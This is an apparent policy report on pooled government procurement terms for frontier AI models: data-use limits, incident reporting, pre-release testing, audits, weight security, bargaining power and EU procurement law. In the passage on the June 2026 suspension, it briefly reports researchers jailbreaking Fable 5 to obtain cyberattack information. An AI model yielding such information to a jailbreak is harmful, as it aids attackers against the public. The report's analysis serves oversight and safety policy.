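# Safety and security terms that a coalition of government AI buyers could realistically demand

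## What a pooled contract term is and how to judge one

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them, and governments pay to use them for work that ranges from office tasks to military planning. Usually each ministry or agency buys on its own and either negotiates the terms or accepts those offered.

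A pooled contract term is a clause that several governments, acting as a coalition, agree to demand in the same wording. Each government puts the clause into its own contracts with the companies that train the models (the developers) or with resellers. The governments do not have to place a joint order.

Government buyers would pool their terms because a lone buyer of an off-the-shelf product rarely writes the contract. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, part of a guide for public buyers, advises buyers of off-the-shelf AI to compare the vendor's standard license terms with their needs and look for gaps. Buyers of customized AI can add their own requirements. Frontier models are mostly off-the-shelf products, so an agency usually starts from the developer's text, whereas a coalition would try to start from its own. The guide also warns that unrealistic demands can prolong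 negotiations or make them fail. A coalition that asks for something no developer can provide will not find a supplier, even if its members agree on the wording.

### Who signs the contract

Governments get access to frontier models by three routes. The simplest is a direct contract with the developer. France's Ministry of the Armed Forces awarded one to the French developer Mistral AI in January 2026, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. It is a framework agreement, a standing contract that many bodies can use. It lets the armed forces and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission use Mistral's models, which will run on France's own infrastructure.

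On the second route, a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft hosts models from several developers and sells access under its own contract. An agency that already rents computing from the provider can add a model with little new paperwork.

The third route is through an integrator, a company that builds someone else's model into a larger system. Anthropic's model Claude runs on US classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). In Europe, the software company SAP (2025) announced that it would supply Mistral's models through its business platform, with an offering for public services and regulated sectors that starts in Germany.

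On the second and third routes, the government's contract is with a company that did not train the model. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out that rights and remedies depend on who holds the contract. When the government buys through an integrator, a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer may determine how the government can use the model. Suppose a coalition member's cloud contract requires the provider to report any serious incident within 72 hours. The developer is the company most likely to know of an incident, but it has no duty to report one unless its own contract with the provider repeats the requirement.

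Lawyers deal with this by "flowing down" the terms, which means obliging each company in the chain to impose them on the next. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, a model contract for Australian federal agencies, includes several such terms. The seller must make its subcontractors comply with the requirements relevant to them, and must write those requirements into any contract it makes in connection with the deal. If the buyer tells it to, the seller must also use its own legal rights against a subcontractor or other third party. Another option, for resold products, is for the seller to arrange a separate contract between the buyer and the original vendor, on stated terms or, if there are none, on substantially the same terms as the main contract. The seller may use only an underlying AI model that the buyer has approved, and it stays fully responsible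 for the service whatever the buyer approves.

None of this gives a reseller power over the developer. A small integrator can pass a term down to OpenAI or Anthropic only if the developer agrees to sign it, and the integrator probably has less bargaining power than the government. A pooled term therefore needs either a direct contract with the developer or a coalition willing to turn away sellers who cannot get the developer's signature.

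### How a contract term differs from a law, a pledge and a policy

The same promise, such as letting a government laboratory test a model before release, can take four legal forms. A law binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company sells to the state. A contract term binds only the parties that signed the contract, and the company accepts it in return for payment.

In a voluntary agreement, a developer makes a commitment that no sale depends on. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* describes agreements from May 2026 in which the three companies let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate new models before deployment. A developer that left such an agreement might face political consequences but would not lose a contract for doing so.

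The weakest form is a policy that the developer writes and can change on its own, such as its terms of service. A contract can override such a policy. For example, under the Digital Transformation Agency template, a seller's "I agree" click-through terms have no force, and the limits on using the buyer's data still apply even if an employee clicks.

People disagree about how much a contract can accomplish. Tillipman argues that the United States has drifted into regulating military AI by contract, and that contracts lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes. As evidence, she cites a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI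 negotiated its own Pentagon deal within days, then announced amendments by March 2 after a public backlash.

She objects mainly to settling surveillance and lethal force this way, and a safety-minded coalition would ask for more modest terms, but two of her points still apply. First, a later administration can drop a contract term or ask for the reverse. For example, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. Second, the usual remedies, money and termination, come only after a breach. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that US commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. A buyer that dependent is unlikely to cancel because the developer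 filed an incident report late.

In exchange, contracts offer speed, because governments with quite different legal systems can adopt the same clause without waiting for their legislatures to pass the same law.

### Five candidate terms of two kinds

Five terms are serious candidates for pooling:

- Data-use limits forbid the developer to use what government staff type into a model, or what the model returns, for anything except providing the service.
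- Incident notification obliges the developer to tell the coalition about specified failures or security breaches within a set time.
- Pre-deployment access gives government evaluation institutes, most of them linked through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a chance to test a model before its release.
- Audit rights let the coalition, or an independent auditor, check whether the company does what it has promised.
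- Security standards for model weights set how well the developer must protect the trained numbers that make up a model, since whoever copies them can run it.

Some of these terms are product terms, which cover only the system or service the government buys. Others cover how the developer runs its whole business. The Australian rule that a seller may use a buyer's data only to perform the contract is a product term, because the developer can handle that agency's data separately without changing its arrangements with other customers.

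A company-wide term also covers models and operations the buyer may never use. Weight security is the clearest example. A developer generally serves a given model to all its customers from copies of the same weights, so guarding only the government's copy achieves very little. A thief who takes a copy from the systems that serve banks has also taken the model that ministries use.

Buyers can sort a term by asking whether the developer could comply by building a separate government edition and leaving its other products unchanged. If so, the term is a product term, and the cost of complying stays roughly in line with the size of the government contract and can be covered by the price. Otherwise the term is company-wide, and the developer has to weigh the contract against changes to a business that earns most of its money elsewhere. A term's wording can change which kind it is. A duty to report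 incidents, for example, is a product term if it covers only the government's own service, but becomes company-wide if it extends to the developer's internal research.

### Acceptance, verification and exit

A term is worth pooling only if it passes three tests. One is acceptance, which means that the developers whose models the coalition wants would sign it. The best evidence is what they have already signed, followed by what they promise in their own policies and what they have objected to in public drafts. General statements in favor of safety or openness are weak evidence.

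A term is verifiable if the coalition could find out that a developer had broken it. A term fails this test if only the developer can see the relevant facts, even if the developer sincerely promises to comply. The coalition does not need to learn of every breach, but it must learn of them often enough, and soon enough, that a developer could not count on hiding them.

Exit is a developer's refusal to sell to the coalition on its terms, either altogether or for its best models. Partial exit is harder to notice because the developer still appears on the list of suppliers while private customers get the newer model. Exit and acceptance are separate tests because a developer may object loudly but sign anyway to get a valuable contract, or sign without complaint and then keep its newest model out of the government's catalog.

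A ban on training with government data should easily pass the tests of acceptance and exit, but it is weak on verification unless backed by something else, such as an audit. One customer's documents add little to what a developer can train on, so the developer gives up little by agreeing and has no obvious reason to leave. But an agency that uses a hosted model sees only the model's answers, not the data the developer assembles for its next model. Pre-deployment access is easier to verify, because an evaluation institute knows whether it has received the model, but acceptance is uncertain. CAISI told Reuters that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but that record doesn't show whether developers who hand models over voluntarily would accept a binding duty to do so.

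### Shared wording without shared purchasing

Public buyers already share contract language for AI. The largest such effort with a documented membership is the GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local agencies that formed in 2023 and counted 850 member agencies in May 2025. It publishes a template vendor agreement, a model AI policy, an incident response plan and a disclosure form for vendors called the AI FactSheet. Agencies may "borrow, edit, and adopt" the documents, so two members can end up with different clauses from the same template.

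The network now shares contracts as well as templates. Cities Today's *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub* describes an online repository, set up with the procurement company Pavilion, where agencies can find and reuse existing contracts. Members have submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, which one agency negotiates and others may then use, though each agency still decides what to buy.

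Published figures on vendors' behavior cover the FactSheet, not the vendor agreement. Vendors that join the GovAI Coalition registry pledge to complete the form and keep it up to date. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Disclosure or Marketing?* that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies use the form, although only 39 completed sheets were available for their analysis as of October 2025. They scored each sheet from one to three for how much information it gave, and interviewed 19 vendors and officials.

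Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score on this. But 22 sheets got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one sheets reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. This is partly because vendors saw a publicly searchable form as advertising; one spoke of wanting to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors also worried about legal exposure and competitors. The GovAI Coalition's reviewers mainly checked whether a form was complete and left each agency to judge the quality of the answers.

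In this case, vendors accepted a term that buyers could not readily verify. It is less certain how far this applies to frontier developers. The vendors whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed had at most 200 staff and sold things like proposal evaluation and survey analysis to local government. Small firms want the exposure that a public registry brings. OpenAI does not need it, so their willingness to sign up is weak evidence that OpenAI would. The verification problem probably carries over, since a larger company has at least as much reason to answer an open-ended question vaguely.

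An expert community supported by the European Commission published model clauses for buying AI in April 2023 and revised them that September. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* consist of a full version for high-risk AI (a category in the EU's AI Act that carries extra duties), a lighter version for other systems, and a commentary. Inside Privacy dates the update to March 5, 2025 and describes the clauses as non-binding. According to a disclaimer in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), the text is a working document that does not represent the Commission's official position, and anyone who uses it does so on their own responsibility. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, considers the update minor and criticizes the commentary for giving buyers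 little help in fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract.

Australia's version is more developed. AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), from the government's own law office, explains that the March 2025 clauses cover suppliers that use AI in their services and systems built to order. The clauses do not form a complete contract, and buyers choose and tailor the ones they need. techpartner.news' *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* reports that the cloud template followed later that year. This template fits frontier models better because it covers off-the-shelf AI that the seller delivers as a cloud service. It includes limits on data use, a duty to notify the buyer immediately of AI incidents and hazards, and audit rights, with an optional clause on auditing the seller's records about the AI system. The template mostly covers the product rather than the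 rest of the developer's business, and no clause heading mentions model weights or testing before a model's public release.

Australian agencies do not have to use the model clauses. In *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) expect other customers to follow them at least in part, but this is a law firm's forecast, not a measure of uptake. Neither Australia nor the European Commission appears to have published how many vendors have signed contracts containing its clauses. There also seems to be no public record of a frontier developer signing any of the three templates as written.

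### No joint purchase so far

As of early October 2026, no group of allied governments appears to have bought frontier AI jointly. France and Germany have come closest. In November 2025 they declared their intention to form a public-private partnership with Mistral and SAP. *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), a joint press release published by Germany's digital ministry (BMDS), describes plans for AI in public administration, including a shared system for managing government finances and resources. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* gave mid-2026 as the expected date for binding framework agreements, with deployment between 2026 and 2030. It is not clear from the public record whether the two governments signed those agreements.

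Other allied dealings with developers have been about getting access. In July 2026 the European Commission was in talks with Anthropic over Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. The Commission wanted to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations access to the model, and had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The US government had just lifted export controls on Mythos, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) likewise describes Washington as deciding which allies get the most cyber-capable models. A coalition without the United States can therefore lose access to a model even when the developer has accepted every term and wants to sell.

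## How much bargaining power a coalition would have

A coalition has bargaining power over a developer if the developer would lose something by refusing to sell to it. If the coalition were made up of allied governments outside the United States, a leading developer would probably lose little compared with what it earns from everyone else. That loss may still be enough for the coalition to win terms that cost the developer little. It is hard to say how costly those terms could be, because the most important figure, what governments pay developers, is missing.

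### What governments spend with developers

No frontier developer appears to publish the share of its revenue that comes from governments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that Anthropic relies heavily on US federal contracts, but gives no figure. There are signs, however, that the share is small. Bove reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, which would be hard to justify from federal contracts alone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes that model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, far more than any government employs.

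Budgets are a better guide to bargaining power than the number of government users, though a loose one, because several developers have sold to US agencies at nominal prices. According to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), the Pentagon has allocated $2.3 billion in 2027 for Palantir's Maven system. That money pays for the whole program, so only part of it can reach the developer whose model Maven uses. Even if all of it did, one of the Pentagon's flagship AI programs would supply less than 4% of the revenue of a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue, a realistic round number for a market leader.

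Allied governments outside the United States probably spend a good deal less. A reasonable guess is that their combined share is 2%, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. Anthropic has filed for a stock-market listing, and its prospectus may eventually narrow this range.

### The condition for acceptance

A developer that treats a term purely as a business matter will accept it if:

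*margin on coalition sales + side benefits ≥ cost of compliance + cost to the rest of the business*

The margin is what remains of the coalition's payments after the developer covers the cost of serving it. Side benefits are whatever else the developer gains, such as a reputation that helps it sell to banks, or goodwill among governments that also regulate it. The cost of compliance covers the staff, lawyers and engineers who carry out the term. The last item, what the developer loses with customers outside the coalition, is close to zero for a product term but can outweigh everything else for a company-wide term.

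In an example with invented numbers, a developer has revenue of $60 billion a year, 2% of it from the coalition, and a 50% margin. The coalition then pays $1.2 billion a year, and the developer would lose $0.6 billion of annual margin by walking away.

Now suppose the coalition demands that its evaluation institutes test each new model before anyone can use it. The developer releases one major model a year, which adds $10 billion in annual revenue, or $5 billion in margin. Delaying the global release by 30 days would cost the developer about $0.41 billion. The coalition's business is worth $0.6 billion, so with no side benefits, the developer would accept if compliance cost less than about $0.19 billion. A 90-day delay would cost about $1.23 billion, twice what the coalition's business is worth. Before any compliance costs, the developer would break even at a delay of about 44 days.

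Either of two changes to the wording would make the term far cheaper. The coalition could make testing a condition of delivery, so that only the coalition has to wait and the developer may release the model to everyone else on schedule. If the coalition accounts for 2% of the new model's sales too, the cost falls by a factor of fifty. Alternatively, the institutes could test the model while the developer is still running its own checks. If 25 days of a 30-day test overlap with those checks, the test delays the release by only five days.

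| What the term holds up (invented numbers) | Margin lost with 30 days of testing | Margin lost with 90 days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Release to all customers | $410 million | $1,230 million |
| Release to all customers, with 25 days of overlap | $70 million | $890 million |
| Delivery to the coalition only | $8 million | $25 million |

Overlap is realistic, since Anthropic's statement describes the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, for thousands of hours in total. Under a delivery condition, government staff go without the new model while everybody else has it, a weakness that the table leaves out. Most of the burden of the term falls on the coalition itself, and its members may not tolerate that for 90 days.

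The example is simplified, so the true cost of a delay could be higher or lower. Sales of a new model build up over time, so the first 30 days probably bring in less than a twelfth of the year's revenue, which lowers the cost. Customers who leave for a rival during the delay may stay away, which raises it. This effect shrinks if every developer has to wait equally long, which is one of the better reasons to demand the same term from all of them. Two major releases a year would double the cost and reduce the break-even delay to about 22 days for each.

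The coalition's share of revenue matters more than any of this. At 0.5%, its business is worth $0.15 billion in margin, too little to cover even a 30-day global delay. At 5%, it is worth $1.5 billion, which would cover a 90-day delay.

### Scarce computing capacity

A developer that turns the coalition away may lose less than the whole margin, which the calculations so far assume it would lose. Running a frontier model takes many specialized chips, and a developer with more demand than chips can sell the capacity the coalition had been using to someone else. If it could resell 80% of that capacity at the same margin, it would lose only $0.12 billion by leaving.

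Some signs suggest that capacity is short. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that subscribers could spend only half of their weekly usage limit on Fable 5, and only for the first week, before having to pay separately for it. That looks like rationing, though Anthropic may just have wanted to charge more for its best model. It isn't clear how long a shortage would last, but a coalition would have more bargaining power if it negotiated when chips were plentiful.

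A shortage also gives governments something to offer, because they control land, building permits and connections to the power grid, which developers and cloud companies need for new data centers. A government that speeds up a data center may do more for a developer than one that buys a few thousand subscriptions. That help would count as a side benefit in the acceptance condition, and could easily be the largest benefit in it.

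### The June 2026 suspension

The risk that Washington would cut off a model its developer was willing to sell became real in June 2026. Anthropic had recently extended access to Mythos, its most capable model line, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). On June 9 the company released Fable 5, a version of the same underlying model with more safeguards, to customers worldwide.

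On June 12, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

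The US government was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic complied but objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the technique was narrow, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. It also repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

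The administration lifted the order in stages. In late June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress", as Fortune (2026) reported, and more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5. The administration lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after the shutdown according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with extra safeguards that passed some cybersecurity questions to an older model, and some users complained that it had become worse at coding. Users abroad still had to wait for Mythos 5 after the order ended. Enterprise AI World reports that only selected US organizations had it at first, while Anthropic kept coordinating with Washington about wider access, including for its international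 partners.

Anthropic also made commitments to the US government. GovCon Wire lists four, including pre-release access for evaluation, and Bove adds that Anthropic would set up dedicated research teams to keep its models in line with government priorities. A coalition would want to write much of this into a contract, but the US government got it without buying anything. Bove suggests that Anthropic was motivated by more than its federal contracts, since an open conflict with the administration could have spoiled its stock-market listing. On the invented numbers above, an 18-day shutdown of a new model costs about $0.25 billion in margin. A home government can threaten losses of that size at any time, while a coalition has to offer money.

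No jointly negotiated term can prevent another such order. Contracts commonly excuse a seller from doing what the law forbids, so a coalition might not receive damages either. It could still ask for immediate notice of any such order, a refund for the time lost, and a guaranteed older model to fall back on, as Anthropic's customers had in June. A buyer that gets its AI through an integrator needs these terms as much as one with a direct contract. Greenberg Traurig warns that the order reached any product that sends requests to the restricted models, including products set up to adopt a developer's newest model automatically.

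Foreign governments might also have less American support if they lose access again. In June, American customers lost access too, which presumably added to the pressure for a quick settlement. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals. Once developers can do this reliably, a similar order would not affect US customers, and few people in Washington would have a reason to resolve it quickly.

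### With the United States or without it

If the United States joined and its purchases raised the coalition's share from 2% to 5%, again an invented figure, the coalition's business would be worth $1.5 billion in margin to the developer. More importantly, the coalition would include the government that can stop deliveries, and a developer that refused a term might have trouble getting export licenses.

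The US government has little reason to join such a coalition. It already has voluntary testing agreements with developers, and since June it has also had Anthropic's promises. Pooled terms would add little to these and would make it harder for the government to change course. The GSA's proposed clause on refusals suggests that on some points the government wants the opposite of what a safety-minded coalition would ask for. To get the US to join, the coalition might have to adopt American terms.

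The United States also leads coalitions of its own. One of them, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 and joins allies in a supply chain for chips, computing power and critical minerals. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes membership in Pax Silica as conditional on geopolitical alignment, so the coalition gives members access in return for loyalty and does little to help them set conditions for American companies. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and middle powers, takes a more favorable view in *Forging a Pax Silica*. He thinks alliances in which each side needs something from the other survive changes of government better than alliances built on shared values.

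The closest the United States has come to a commitment on access is a statement from August 2026, when home affairs and security ministers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States met in Sydney. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026) records their promise to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models". The promise is welcome ten weeks after the Fable 5 order, but it doesn't define "timely" or rule out another suspension. The Commerce Department issued that order in June, and the Sydney meeting did not bring together trade ministers. The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny. That discussion may be more useful, because a shared answer could become the trigger for a pooled testing term.

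A coalition without the United States keeps control of the wording of its terms but still risks another order like the one in June. It can reduce that risk only by dealing with Washington directly. An analysis from Chatham House, a British think tank, advises countries that rely on a superpower to sign bilateral agreements that guarantee access and state the conditions for suspending it. Such an agreement would at least be with the government that can cut them off, but an administration that put the June order into effect at once might not honor it.

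### The dispute over middle powers' leverage

In 2026, writers on international affairs debated what "middle powers", meaning influential countries other than the United States and China, could get from AI companies. Few of them were writing about procurement, but their arguments are relevant to it because a coalition without the United States would consist of middle powers.

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr are among the optimists. In a Project Syndicate commentary, summarized in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU member states, open their combined markets only to AI companies that meet agreed safety requirements. These would include mandatory testing before deployment and independent audits, two of the five candidate terms.

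Access to a country's whole market is worth much more to a developer than access to its government alone. Suppose that public and private customers in the coalition's countries together supply 30% of the invented developer's revenue. Losing them would cost $9 billion a year in margin, fifteen times as much as losing the governments alone and far more than delaying every release by 90 days. But a government can close a market only by law, so LaForge and Orr's proposal needs legislation in every member country, which is the slow process that pooled contract terms are meant to avoid.

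In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht considers the whole approach hopeless. He argues that a developer that finds a foreign rule burdensome can turn to the US administration, and that European governments now have to fear retaliation. He adds that using a consumer market to shape foreign companies works best the first time, while few people are paying attention, and that AI is now far too prominent for that. He considers the safety provisions of the EU's AI Act well designed but hard to enforce against a developer that strongly objected to them.

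This objection is serious, but it applies more to some of the five terms than to others. Leicht objects to attempts to change how American companies develop AI. Requirements for weight security and a testing rule that delays global release would both do that, and a developer could plausibly complain to Washington about either. It would have a harder time presenting a ban on training with Australian tax records as an attack on American innovation. A contract term is also probably less likely than a law to provoke retaliation, because governments routinely choose their own suppliers and the United States attaches many conditions to its own purchases.

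Leicht makes a proposal of his own in the essay "Alliance Engine", to which Caffarra (2026) wrote a hostile reply, *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*. By Caffarra's account, Leicht wants American developers to provide the models and Europe to provide industrial data and manufacturing expertise. The developers and cloud companies would also get sites for data centers that they cannot build at home. Each side would need the other, so neither could easily go back on the deal.

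Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks this gets the incentives wrong. She focuses on who controls the combined system once a factory depends on a developer's model, and she expects it to be the developer. Europe would keep its factories but lose much of the profit, and its dependence would extend from cloud computing to factory operations. She doesn't believe better-designed contracts can fix this, and wants Europe to build its own computing and software instead.

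The two disagree about what happens after a deal, and Caffarra's worry seems well founded. A government that has rebuilt its processes around one model cannot credibly threaten to leave, so the developer has less reason to accept new terms. This suggests that a coalition should settle its terms before its members build a model deeply into their work, and keep each contract short enough to renegotiate. But building an alternative takes years, and a coalition that needs frontier models in the meantime will have to bargain with whatever leverage it already has.

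Winter-Levy and his co-authors find that control of a chokepoint, a step in the AI supply chain that others cannot easily replace, is useful leverage in almost every future they consider. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints to negotiate access to frontier models, as a cheaper experiment than spending some $500 billion on a model of their own. Threatening to use a chokepoint is too drastic a way to win contract terms, however. Leicht thinks that countries with a strong position in chipmaking could really hurt American AI development, but would ruin their own economies in the process. No country would do that to get an audit clause. Chokepoints might deter Washington from another cut-off, but they would do little to make a developer file its incident reports on time.

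Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities individually, but that together they can preserve some real choice. Gideon Rachman is gloomier in his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). He expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to deepen a dependence that is already dangerous. Both could be right about contract terms, since a coalition can depend on a developer for its models and still be a customer the developer would rather keep.

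### Open-weight models as a fallback

A buyer bargains better if it can do without the seller. For most allied governments, the obvious alternative is an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes so that anyone can run a copy. Once a ministry has the weights on its own machines, no export order can cut off its access to the model. The ministry can also keep its data private without trusting anyone's promise, and the government's evaluation institute can test the model for as long as it likes.

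How far this helps in negotiations depends on what Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones. The premium may be small for drafting letters and summarizing documents, so a coalition that buys mainly for office work could reject a bad contract and lose little. Governments evidently think the premium is large for finding software flaws before attackers do, since they have been trying hard to get Mythos, and this means they depend most on the models whose terms matter most for safety.

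Some of the five terms also don't apply to open-weight models. Protecting weights that anyone can download is pointless, and no contract requires the publisher to report incidents to a ministry that downloaded a copy. The coalition would have to do the monitoring itself and pay for the chips. Several of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, and some allied governments would keep those models out of sensitive systems. Mistral is a more comfortable alternative for Europeans because it isn't based in the United States.

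A partial fallback still has some value. A coalition that moved its routine work to open models would have less business to offer developers, but it could hold out longer in a dispute over the rest. A developer that knew this would be slower to assume that the coalition had to give in.

### The risk that members break ranks

The calculations so far treat the coalition as one buyer. But a developer can offer one member early access to a new model if it drops the coalition's terms, and each member has to wonder whether another will accept first. Leicht raises this problem with an earlier and much more drastic plan, in which middle powers would threaten critical digital infrastructure to stop American AI development. He thinks that plan would reward any country that defected. Members of a buyers' coalition would have a similar but weaker incentive to abandon shared contract terms.

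Coalition members may not stay united, and the acceptance condition gives an idea of how many defections a term can survive. In the worked example, the coalition's business is worth $0.6 billion to the developer and a 30-day global delay costs it $0.41 billion. If members with about a third of the purchases leave, the developer does better to refuse the delay. Terms that cost the developer less can survive more defections. If a product term costs $20 million to carry out, the developer would still do better to sign even if the coalition lost more than 95% of its purchases.

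The members' interests differ considerably. Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) describes middle powers as a varied group whose competing values will often limit their enthusiasm for joint projects. It expects shifting combinations of countries to work together on different issues instead of forming a united front. In autumn 2026, 20 countries and the EU issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. The signatories ranged from Norway, Finland and Canada to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that the United Kingdom did not sign.

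Britain would be an awkward member of a purchasing coalition because its AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before release without any pooled term requiring it. A country with that kind of access gains little from making it a contractual right for everyone, and could lose its privileged position. The countries with the least access have the most to gain, but they tend to have small budgets and no institute that could run the tests. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* describes a special relationship with a superpower as one of the two main routes to frontier AI, and warns that Washington has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain. A member that leaves the coalition for a private deal may therefore get worse terms than it expects, but it may not discover this until after it has left.

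A coalition can make side deals less attractive. The usual tool is a most-favored-customer clause, which obliges the seller to extend any better terms it gives one member to all the others. A developer that wanted to win over one government with early access would then have to offer it to the whole coalition. Developers would resist a clause that covered prices, but one limited to access and safety terms would burden them very little unless they planned to split the coalition.

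## What procurement law lets buyers ask for

The coalition's members may have no right to demand a term, even if a developer would accept it. Private customers can attach almost any condition to a purchase, but procurement law limits what public buyers can require so that companies can compete on equal terms. Terms about the product rarely conflict with these limits, but company-wide terms often do, especially in the EU, where a government may set conditions for what it buys but not for how the seller runs the rest of its business.

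### The link to the subject matter

Most large public contracts in the EU fall under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014). A buyer can make a demand either an award criterion, which earns bidders points, or a performance condition, which the winner must meet while carrying out the contract. Articles 67 and 70 require both to be linked to the subject matter of the contract, meaning the goods or services the government is buying.

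The link can be fairly loose. Under Article 67(3), a criterion need only relate to the purchase in some respect at some stage of its life cycle, including how the seller produces or provides it. But recital 97, in the directive's preamble, excludes conditions about general corporate policy. A ministry may ask for recycled paper, for example, but can't require the paper company to have an environmental policy. Recitals are not binding in themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

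The best-known ruling on this distinction is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2012), a case about coffee. In August 2008 the Dutch province of North Holland invited bids to supply drinks machines and their ingredients. It offered points for ingredients with the organic label EKO or the fair trade label Max Havelaar. It also required every bidder to meet "criteria of sustainability of purchases and socially responsible business" and to explain how it did so. The Commission sued over the tender.

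The court accepted that a buyer may favor organic and fair trade ingredients. The criterion covered only what the province was buying, not the bidders' general purchasing policy, and did not have to concern a physical property of the coffee. The province still lost on this point because it named the labels without listing the standards behind them or accepting other proof that a product met them.

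The company-wide requirement failed completely. The law contained a closed list of what buyers could check about a bidder's technical ability, and responsible business conduct was not on it. The Court of Justice also found the wording too vague for bidders to know what they had to show. The Netherlands argued that the requirement was a performance condition, but the province had put it among the tests of bidders' suitability and worded it in general terms. The court did not rule on the Commission's argument that the requirement lacked a link to the contract's subject matter. That open question matters less today because the 2014 directive expressly requires the link for performance conditions too.

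*EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), an older case about electricity, is closer to the problem of model weights. The same court let an Austrian buyer favor renewable power, but not award points for renewable power that a bidder could supply beyond the buyer's own needs, because that power was for other customers. It also held that a buyer may not use an award criterion that it neither intends nor is able to verify, so verification of award criteria is a legal requirement in the EU as well as a practical one.

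### The proposed replacement

On September 9, 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2014 directive and two related ones. The EU institutions want to finish negotiating by the end of 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* (2026). The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes in *From three Directives to one Regulation* that the new rules would apply only two years after they enter into force. If everything goes to plan, they would apply from about 2030, so a coalition that wants terms sooner has to work with the 2014 directive.

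The EU proposal would still require buyers' requirements to be linked to the contract's subject matter. The Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *EU Public Procurement Act takes a step toward fairness* (2026) welcomes the proposal's explicit support for fair trade criteria, which applies only where they have that link. A leaked draft counted indirect links as well as direct ones, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*. If that wording becomes law, government buyers would find it easier to argue that a condition on a developer's wider systems is linked to the model they are buying.

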